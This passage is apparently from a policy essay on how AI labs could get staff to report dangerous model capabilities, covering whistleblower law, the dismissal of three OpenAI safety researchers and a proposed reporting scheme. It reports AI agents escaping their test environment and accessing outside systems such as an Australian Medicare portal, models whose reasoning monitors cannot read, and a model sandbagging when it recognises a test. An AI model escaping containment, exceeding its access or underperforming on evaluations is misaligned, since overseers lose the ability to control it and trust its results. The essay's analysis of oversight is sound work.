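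A lab that has to test can still choose a weak test. Suppose a thorough test would find the capability 90 per cent of the time if it exists, and a hasty one 20 per cent of the time. The lab's expected loss from safeguards and delay is 0.1 × 0.9 × 50 = 4.5 units with the thorough test and 1 unit with the hasty one. By choosing the hasty test, the lab saves 3.5 units and exposes the public to 14 more units of expected harm. This is the main reason to have someone else run the test, or at least see how the lab ran it.

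Compulsory tests also miss whatever nobody thought to test for, so the lab would still depend on staff reports, and no law can order people to notice things. A lab that wanted to stay ignorant could do so without telling anyone to keep quiet. It could understaff its safety team, discourage written reports, or leave questions about odd results unanswered until people stopped asking.

### Knowing and waiting: the Australian Medicare portal

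A lab can also know about a problem and be slow to tell the people it affects. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about the access in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September.

Two of these dates are given only as months, so the delays are ranges. OpenAI took between 32 and 91 days to find out, and another 10 to 40 days to tell the government. During the second delay, Australian officials could not check their own records or close the gap, because they didn't know it existed.

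The dates apply to the company as a whole, so they don't show what individual staff knew. An engineer might have noticed something strange in June and kept it to themselves, which a better internal channel could have fixed. Or nobody may have looked at the logs until August. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) mentions that OpenAI had been reviewing its agents' past activities and notifying the organisations affected, so the August discovery may have come from that review. In that case, the company failed to look between June and August, and people who already had the information decided to wait until September. They may have spent some of that time working out what the agents had touched, but a company can tell a victim about an incident before it knows the details.

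*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a critical opinion piece by advocates for whistleblowers, lists other cases besides the portal, including a German-language wiki and websites of US government agencies. It says OpenAI kept at least one incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said of the delays, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

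In a lawsuit filed on 16 November, California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped their testing environment. Better monitoring and quicker reports from staff would help a company that missed such signs, but a company that ignored them already had the reports. The state also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little beyond public information and redacted messages. OpenAI says it published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected. No court had tested the allegations when the state filed them.

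### Exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to choose between their vested equity and their freedom to criticise the company. LawAI explains that the agreements would have applied for life, even to criticism that only repeated publicly known facts. After the terms became public, OpenAI apologised and promised to drop them from future contracts.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". According to Sayidali and colleagues, the signatories also found whistleblower laws of little use because many of the risks they feared were still legal. They asked companies to let staff raise such risks anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable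 independent organisation.

Exit agreements mostly restrict what people say after they leave, but they also affect internal reports. A manager who wants to ignore a finding has less to fear if the employee who reported it can never discuss it elsewhere. OpenAI changed its policy on these agreements, but LawAI points out that US law still lets companies ask staff to sign broad confidentiality agreements. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce them against whistleblowers, but few employees can predict when.

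### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The dispute is about their contact with outsiders and their handling of information, and none of them is known to have lost their job for reporting a dangerous capability through the internal channel. Colleagues deciding whether to report something will still draw conclusions from the dismissals.

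The background is a disagreement about how much of its models' reasoning a lab should be able to see. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and OpenAI's staff used these chains of thought to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation syndicated in Hindustan Times, the three had warned inside the company about new designs that could make models more capable but harder to understand. A lab that adopts such a design will know less about what its models do, whatever its intentions.

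In August, Balesni and others at OpenAI proposed that companies agree not to build models whose reasoning humans can't read. Balesni says he discussed the idea with a board member and a senior executive. He also says he removed company secrets before sharing the proposal, and that OpenAI authorised him to speak with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the safety nonprofit Redwood Research.

On 1 September a technology news site, The Information, reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began investigating the leak and asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Its security officers found that some of the researchers had set their chats with Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI called all three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies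 leaking anything to The Information, and the researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer | What OpenAI has said since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations and used disappearing messages | OpenAI had authorised the contact, and he took out sensitive details | Signal was not approved, but its use was not the only reason |
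| Korbak | He communicated with an outside party through unapproved channels and used disappearing messages | Talking to METR, the nonprofit investigating the Hugging Face attack, was his job | The same |
| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once | The access itself was not the problem |

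OpenAI says publicly that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information. Its statement of 9 October, quoted at length in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, refers to a breach "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". The company says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It has also referred to a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, but has not published details. Employers often have legal and personal reasons to keep such details private, and a company that suspects a leak of its most valuable designs has to investigate it.

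The critics find the explanation hard to believe. Wiblin argues that the reasons looked like pretexts because they were weak and differed from person to person, yet OpenAI dismissed all three at the same hour. Koch adds that two days earlier, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord that committed companies to work with outside evaluators. Korbak wrote that nobody gave him anything in writing or told him what he had said that was wrong, or when he had said it, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI fired him because he had warned for months about losing the ability to monitor models.

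Neither account is proven. The public evidence does not show who spoke to The Information, which written rules applied to Signal that summer, or what the larger breach was. Giving three people different reasons could indicate a pretext, but a leak investigation that searches several phones and accounts may also turn up separate breaches. The disappearing messages can't settle the matter, because any evidence they held for or against the researchers is gone. Even Balesni has considered an innocent explanation, writing that part of him wished it had been "just a badly executed investigation".

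The dismissals can discourage other staff from raising concerns, whether or not they were justified. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes the three as writing that employees are "now unclear on where they stand". Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He is a party to the dispute, and nobody has published a count of how many staff feel this way, but the fear would be reasonable. An employee who sees OpenAI dismiss the main technical contact for an outside investigation, and can't find out which rule he broke, doesn't know how to avoid breaking it. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors, which would help whichever side is right.

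Sayidali and colleagues report that in January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objection and accused her of discriminating against a colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues comment that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation.

### A federal whistleblower bill

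The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced on 15 May 2025, would protect staff at US labs who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. They could report it inside the company or, if the company doesn't want to listen, to the government. The researcher who saw a model write a working attack on 2 March would have a good claim to this protection, provided they reasonably believed the danger was that serious. The existing protections in California and Europe are narrower or depend on a legal breach.

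The bill also counts a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger as a violation that staff may report, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). People would have six years to file a claim, and the bill offers them no reward. It also bars companies from using contracts signed in advance to force disputes into private arbitration. The Legal 500 reads the bill as already covering contractors, while Sayidali and colleagues credit that protection to a later version.

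That version is an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Grassley and Senator Chris Coons put forward in June 2026. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in that month's elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes lawmakers still trying to attach other measures to the defence bill. Any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to start again.

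Even if the bill passes, it will mainly protect a person's job, and they could still be sued for revealing trade secrets. LawAI notes that since 2016, federal law has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Someone who reports a dangerous capability that breaks no law may not have that immunity.

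### Who in government would receive a report?

Protecting whistleblowers is of limited use if nobody in government can understand their reports. LawAI recommends that any federal law create a hotline or a designated office. Companies would also worry less about their secrets if a single secure office were the only protected route.

In June 2024, a group of policy researchers proposed a more elaborate arrangement called coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities. A dual-use capability can serve both attack and defence. For example, a model that finds software flaws can help either criminals or the people who repair the software. The proposal is modelled on how security researchers report such flaws privately before publishing them. Companies, outside researchers and others who find a capability would send evidence of it to a coordinator within the US government. The coordinator would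 pass the important reports to "defenders", meaning agencies and companies able to reduce the danger, to give them as much time as possible before the capability became public. In one of the proposal's examples, a developer finds before release that a model is good at cyberattacks, and the government and AI companies use the model to strengthen critical infrastructure.

This gives a report a purpose beyond stopping a launch. A lab that restricts its own model doesn't protect anyone from a rival's model that gains the same skill three months later, whereas a warning to hospitals and software makers helps against both. The proposal's weak point is deciding what to report. Many of the experts interviewed for it thought existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague, and vague definitions lead cautious companies to report too much and others too little. The proposal also built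 on reporting duties in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

More recent bills address some of the same issues. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) describes one that would require large AI suppliers to notify the Defense Department within 72 hours of any "information, incident or development" that poses an acute national security risk. That wording could cover a capability that has not yet harmed anyone, which the incident laws mostly leave out.

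| Proposal | Who would tell whom | When |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated disclosure, 2024 | Companies and other finders tell a federal coordinator, who alerts defenders | Before the capability becomes public |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Staff tell the government or their employer | Whenever they choose, since the bill protects reports but doesn't require them |
| S. 5601 | Large AI suppliers tell the Defense Department | Within 72 hours |
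| American AI Security Act | Developers open their models to the NSA | Before release, for 30 to 60 days |

The choice of recipient will affect who comes forward. The NSA has the specialists and secure facilities, but part of its job is to break into foreign networks. A researcher who reports that a model can do the same might reasonably wonder whether the agency will want to contain the capability or use it. A civilian office would face less suspicion but would need years to hire comparable experts.

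### Does an outside route strengthen internal reporting?

A credible outside route gives managers a reason to take internal reports seriously. Suppose that acting on a dangerous finding costs the lab 50 units, as before, and that ignoring it costs 200 units if the finder goes to the authorities. The lab will act if it thinks the chance of that is above 25 per cent. A law that makes staff less afraid to go outside can raise the lab's estimate above that threshold, and most staff would then not need to go outside because the lab would act on their internal reports. EPA's policy has a similar effect by denying a reduced penalty to companies whose employees reach the government first.

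The opposing argument is Polinsky and Shavell's again. If an ignored finding is likely to get out, each finding costs the lab more, and a lab that is free not to test may stop testing. The next table combines the figures from the two examples and assumes that the lab doesn't pay for harm to others.

| Chance that an ignored finding gets out | Expected cost to the lab of a dangerous finding | If testing is optional | If testing is compulsory |
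|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | The lab tests and ignores a dangerous result | The lab tests and ignores a dangerous result |
| 10% | 20 | The lab doesn't test | The lab tests and ignores a dangerous result |
| 40% | 50 | The lab doesn't test | The lab tests and acts |

On these figures, compulsory tests and an outside reporting route protect the public only when combined. The lab can ignore test results if staff have no outside route for reporting them, and staff have less to report if tests aren't compulsory. The table leaves out capabilities that staff discover by accident, for which an outside route helps even if the lab runs no tests.

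Labs can also respond by telling their own staff less. If any of 200 employees might take a finding outside, managers may share it with only ten, and an engineer who would have recognised a related problem never hears of it. OpenAI's leak investigation shows how quickly suspicion of outside contact can spread to people whose jobs require it. There is less evidence that staff would skip the internal channel altogether, since many of the whistleblowers described earlier told someone inside first.

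Confidentiality is a legitimate concern, but it can also be a convenient excuse. LawAI warns that a law protecting every disclosure about advanced models would let a company obtain a rival's secrets by hiring its staff. Some labs are trying to separate safety information from commercial secrets. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff access similar to an employee's, and told its staff to share information with them except in certain categories, including model architectures. That exclusion protects Anthropic's most valuable designs, but it also covers the subject that most worried the three OpenAI researchers, since a model's architecture helps determine whether anyone can follow its reasoning. When OpenAI ran a pilot with METR and Redwood, METR said the company had redacted some of the findings it could share.

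Leaking hazardous details differs from leaking trade secrets because the harm falls on the public. If every organisation that receives a report has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 5 per cent with five recipients and 18 per cent with 20. A coordinator who alerts every possible defender could therefore spread the knowledge it was meant to contain. This is a strong reason not to give the press a working method, but a weaker reason not to tell a secure office. The first message seldom needs to include the hazardous details. "The model broke into a fully updated browser without help" is enough to make a specialist call back, and the attack can stay on the lab's computers until someone with the right clearance comes to see it.

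## How could a lab combine these ideas in one scheme?

The eight rules below illustrate how a lab could combine the ideas above. They are untested, and applying the economic theory to a lab is still an inference. In this example, a team has twelve weeks of open access to a powerful model while the lab trains it and begins to use it internally.

| Rule | Problem it answers | Evidence or theorem behind it |
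|---|---|---|
| Every two weeks, each team member signs a list of worrying or surprising capabilities, or writes "nothing to report" | Silence is easy and leaves no trace | Everyone can verify a calendar date, but not the date of a private discovery |
| A team that has reported no finding gets less computing and access from week 5, and less again from week 9 | Rewards for reporting are expensive while silence stays comfortable | Curello and Sinander's Theorem 2, on graduated deadlines |
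| A team whose finding leads to restrictions gets computing for other work, credit for the discovery and any bonus tied to the launch | The finder's conflict of interest | Curello and Sinander's Proposition 0; Li's result that people conceal findings that lower their pay |
| Late reports carry no punishment if they are voluntary | Someone who has missed a date has a reason to stay silent | The US aviation regulator's treatment of late reports about events it would not otherwise know of |
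| Honest false alarms carry no penalty | Doubt and embarrassment | Early claims about Mythos Preview, which looked less impressive after checking |
| The receiver has time limits, which are shorter for more severe reports | Managers may sit on a report | California's deadlines for reporting incidents |
| The lab checks a random sample of everyone's logs | Some findings stay hidden, and some go unnoticed | Madsen's model of partial evidence; the break-ins that sat in Anthropic's transcripts for months |
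| An outside recipient takes reports that the lab does not act on | The lab may prefer not to act | The 30 whistleblower cases, most of which ended with a report to an outsider |

### What the team signs and what it receives

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) is the closest published proposal. It was written for a hypothetical US government project to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at all kinds of mental work. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, and also whenever the computing power behind a model grew by a set amount or the model showed a capability on a fixed list. The threshold for reporting would be well below the one that would force the project to pause. A lab's statement should therefore cover signs of danger as well as proven capabilities.

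Individual signatures make silence harder to excuse, but someone who has signed one false statement has a reason to sign another. The safe harbour therefore has to cover earlier false statements, as long as the person corrects them before the lab discovers the capability or asks about it. It should not cover anyone who sold software flaws or deliberately misused the model.

The next table shows the computing rights. The credit for a report equals the computing a team would still receive if it stayed silent, plus a tenth of a week for every week left in the project. The figures are invented and leave out discounting for simplicity.

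| Start of week | Weekly computing without a report | Total still to come for a silent team | Credit for reporting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 9 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| 3 | 100% | 7 weeks | 8.0 weeks |
| 5 | 75% | 5 weeks | 5.8 weeks |
| 7 | 75% | 3.5 weeks | 4.1 weeks |
| 9 | 50% | 2 weeks | 2.4 weeks |
| 11 | 50% | 1 week | 1.2 weeks |

A team always loses a tenth of a week for each week it delays reporting. As in Curello and Sinander's model, people report because the reward continues to match what they would gain by staying silent. The declining terms only reduce how much the lab must give up to provide that reward.

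The lab grants the credit once specialists have confirmed the finding and the team has lost its project because the model was restricted. The amount depends on the date, not on how dangerous the capability proves to be or how many reports the team files. Li describes a similar arrangement at Yale, which requires its researchers to disclose inventions promptly in writing and fixes their share of the revenue in advance in a published schedule.

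### What the receiver has to do

| What the report describes | First reply | Decision on access |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that may already be under way, such as a model reaching outside systems | Within an hour | Within 24 hours |
| A possible dangerous capability, with no sign of harm yet | Next working day | Within 3 working days |
| Something odd that the finder can't classify | Within 3 working days | Within 15 days |

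The longest and shortest limits for a decision match California's deadlines for incidents, which METR's *Frontier AI regulations* summarises. The other limits are guesses that a lab would have to adjust.

An hour is a realistic time for delivering an urgent message. Hastings-Woodhouse describes CRITIC, a system the US government set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence. In its first year, it cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The State Department still runs drills with a target of ten minutes.

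For the most urgent cases, she would let even junior staff halt a training run by contacting the one person on duty, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it. The halt would lapse after an hour unless more senior people approved a longer one. She concedes that someone could use this power for sabotage, but the time limit would limit the damage.

### A finder who would lose the project

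On the Monday of week 3, a researcher sees the model write a working attack on a fully updated browser. If she reports it, the lab will probably restrict the model and her team will lose the project. Without the scheme, the team would lose ten weeks of full computing access and get nothing in return, so she would be tempted to wait.

Under the scheme, if she reports now, her team gets 8.0 weeks of computing for other work. If she waits until week 5, the team gets two weeks on the current project and a credit of 5.8 weeks, or 7.8 in total. If she never reports, the team gets 7 weeks, but she has to sign five false statements by the end of week 12. If each fortnight's log check has a 5 per cent chance of revealing what she saw, the lab has about a 23 per cent chance of catching her by then.

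The researcher reports the attack that day. A specialist reproduces it on Tuesday, and by Thursday the head of safety, who has no stake in the launch, limits the model to a dozen people. The team moves to other work, and the researcher writes up the discovery under her own name.

This outcome depends on how much she values the other work. If a week of it is worth only 80 per cent of a week on her own project, the credit of 8.0 weeks is worth 6.4 to her, and she does better by keeping quiet. The lab would have to offer 8.75 weeks to make reporting as good for her as keeping quiet. It can't observe her preferences, so it should be generous, especially to people who are close to finishing something.

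### A finder who is more worried than management

In week 6, a safety researcher finds that the model gives unusually good advice about a dangerous pathogen. He wants tighter restrictions on the model than his managers do, so he has no conflict of interest. By Curello and Sinander's Remark 1, he therefore needs no reward for reporting, and he reports the finding immediately.

Such people may be fairly common. Mills' sources describe debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic about whether to keep the most powerful new models internal, or even stop training new ones.

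The team lead replies on time, decides that the existing filters are good enough and writes down why. The researcher then appeals to a panel. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, three people, ideally from outside the chain of command of the person who raised a technical disagreement, review it. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a similar process, in which a surrogate can speak for the person to keep them anonymous. In a small team, everyone may still guess who it is.

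Suppose the panel agrees with the researcher, but the executives still won't restrict the model. He can then give the outside recipient the executives' written reasons and a description of the capability that leaves out the hazardous details. The executives know this, so they have an incentive to compromise, perhaps by letting only a few cleared staff ask the model about biology while outside experts test it.

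The panel might also side with the managers, and sometimes it would be right. The researcher could still report his concern outside the lab, but he would do so knowing why the panel thought he was wrong.

### A result that turns out to be harmless

In week 2, an engineer with no security training thinks the model has broken into a locked test machine, but he isn't sure. His first statement, due on Friday, includes a question about anything surprising, so he would have to mention it then or deliberately leave it out. Since he won't be penalized for a false alarm, he immediately sends a three-sentence report with the prompt and the model's output.

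A specialist spends two days on the report and finds that the machine ran an old browser with a well-known flaw that earlier models could also exploit. Meanwhile, the lab gives the team computing time for other work. It then sends the engineer a written explanation and adds the case to its examples for staff.

The team earns no credit, and its computing still falls in week 5 as planned. If any report were enough to stop the decline, every team would file one. The false alarm takes two days of a specialist's time, which is well worth it to have engineers who report things they don't understand.

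### How the scheme could fail

Staff may list every oddity to protect themselves. If 200 people each sign six statements in twelve weeks, the lab receives 1,200. If 5 per cent of these contain a concern that takes two days to check, the lab needs two full-time specialists to check them. At 25 per cent it needs ten, and serious reports may have to wait.

If a lab pays only for confirmed findings, staff have one less reason to report trivial ones. Better sorting of reports would also help. IAPS's 2024 proposal for an early-warning system, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, recommends that a standards body or industry group work with developers on a common language for reporting and ranking capabilities.

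A lab might also avoid finding anything by running fewer tests. The team has little reason to do this, since it gets 8.0 weeks of computing for a finding at the start of week 3 and 7 weeks if it has nothing to report. But a manager whose career depends on the launch gets no such compensation, so someone outside the project should run a minimum set of tests at fixed points. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests checkpoints before internal deployment and before a model gets access to more systems or data. At each one, the team would have to convince a board that it was safe to go on.

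The narrowing rights are the most doubtful part of the scheme, because they slow honest teams. A team with nothing to report loses 3 of its 12 weeks of computing. Suppose 2 teams in 100 make a finding, both at the start of week 3. The other 98 teams lose 294 weeks of computing, while the lab saves 6 weeks on the credits it gives. As before, narrowing saves computing overall only if more than half of all teams would find something.

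Full compensation without narrowing is therefore better for most projects. It would give the researcher with the browser attack 11 weeks instead of 8. Narrowing makes more sense for a model so powerful that the lab would want to limit open access anyway until it knew more.

Full compensation works only if the lab keeps its promise. When a launch is running late, managers will be tempted to use the computing they owe to a team that reported. Curello and Sinander discuss a related model by Bird and Frug (2019), in which the principal has to reward disclosures out of a limited budget. A lab has the same problem if several teams report in one month. It could set the computing aside before a project starts and put someone outside the launch in charge of it.

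Promises of leniency are harder to secure. After OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers, it said in a statement reported by Financial Express that it would "continue to be extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. Their former colleagues can't see the full reasons for the dismissals, so they can't judge how much to trust that promise. A lab could promise to give written reasons whenever it dismisses someone within a year of their making a report, and have someone independent of management review those reasons.

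Most of these rules do not cover researchers who leave. Computing resources for other work are no use to someone who has resigned, so the lab would have to pay them in cash instead. It could also ask researchers for a final statement on their last day and extend the safe harbour to former staff.

Without such a route, people will still talk. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) describes how, after Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic, researchers at several companies met in encrypted chats and at private dinners to organise. Those gatherings may be suitable for discussing the pace of AI, but not for describing a working attack. Contractors come and go even more often than employees, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that protecting them may strengthen accountability but also require extra reporting channels.

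### Should a clean evaluation restore a team's rights?

If an independent evaluator tests the model at the end of week 4 and finds nothing dangerous, it seems unfair to cut the team's computing anyway. But in Curello and Sinander's published model, only a report changes the terms, so we can't tell from their theorems whether restoring the computing would help.

A rough calculation suggests that it could. If 95 per cent of teams with nothing to hide pass the evaluation, along with 30 per cent of teams hiding a capability, an honest team's expected loss falls from 3 weeks of computing to 0.15. A team hiding a capability gains 0.9 weeks on average, so the credit for an early report has to rise by the same amount. If 2 of 100 teams have found a dangerous capability, the change is worthwhile as long as each evaluation uses less than about 2.8 weeks of a team's computing.

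More than 30 per cent of hiding teams might pass, because a finder may have discovered the capability through an unusual prompt that no standard test includes. Hastings-Woodhouse also warns that a model may deliberately underperform when it recognises a test. If 90 per cent of hiding teams passed, silence would be worth 11.7 weeks at the start, almost as much as if the lab had never narrowed anything.

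A cautious lab could restore computing power after a clean result but hold back new permissions, such as internet access, until the next evaluation. The team should keep signing statements, since it may discover something in week 5 that nobody could have found in week 4.

### What labs have tried so far

No AI lab appears to have announced a scheme that reduces a team's rights on set dates or promises compensation to staff who discover dangerous capabilities. Some labs have adopted or proposed other parts of the combined scheme.

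OpenAI has gone furthest in making computing depend on documentation. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about the risk.

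In November, OpenAI introduced a monitoring system called Control Room. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job involving AI agents must be linked to an approved safety case, and that the system can cut off a job's access to the model within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. The technology for withdrawing access already exists, so the slow part is getting the information to someone who will give the instruction. However, a safety case covers the risks of a job and doesn't require individual researchers to sign a statement of what they have seen.

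Other proposals would tie access to oversight. Stix and colleagues recommend different levels of access to powerful internal models, with a board and a dedicated team to supervise their use. Delaney and colleagues want a new risk report whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. Microsoft's existing channel covers concerns about the company's safety framework and offers anonymity and protection from retaliation. Stelling and colleagues gave it 75 per cent for speak-up culture.

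OpenAI's programme for outside assessors is the closest thing to a pilot of an outside recipient for staff reports, but it would serve a worried employee badly. Apollo Research, one of the four organisations involved, is sending a team of six for four months. Under the terms described in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger thezvi, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Thezvi welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September.

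Talking to Apollo is also difficult. If an employee approaches the assessors without OpenAI's advance approval, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR report. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. For now, a researcher who believes OpenAI is ignoring a dangerous capability couldn't discuss it with Apollo in any detail without OpenAI finding out.
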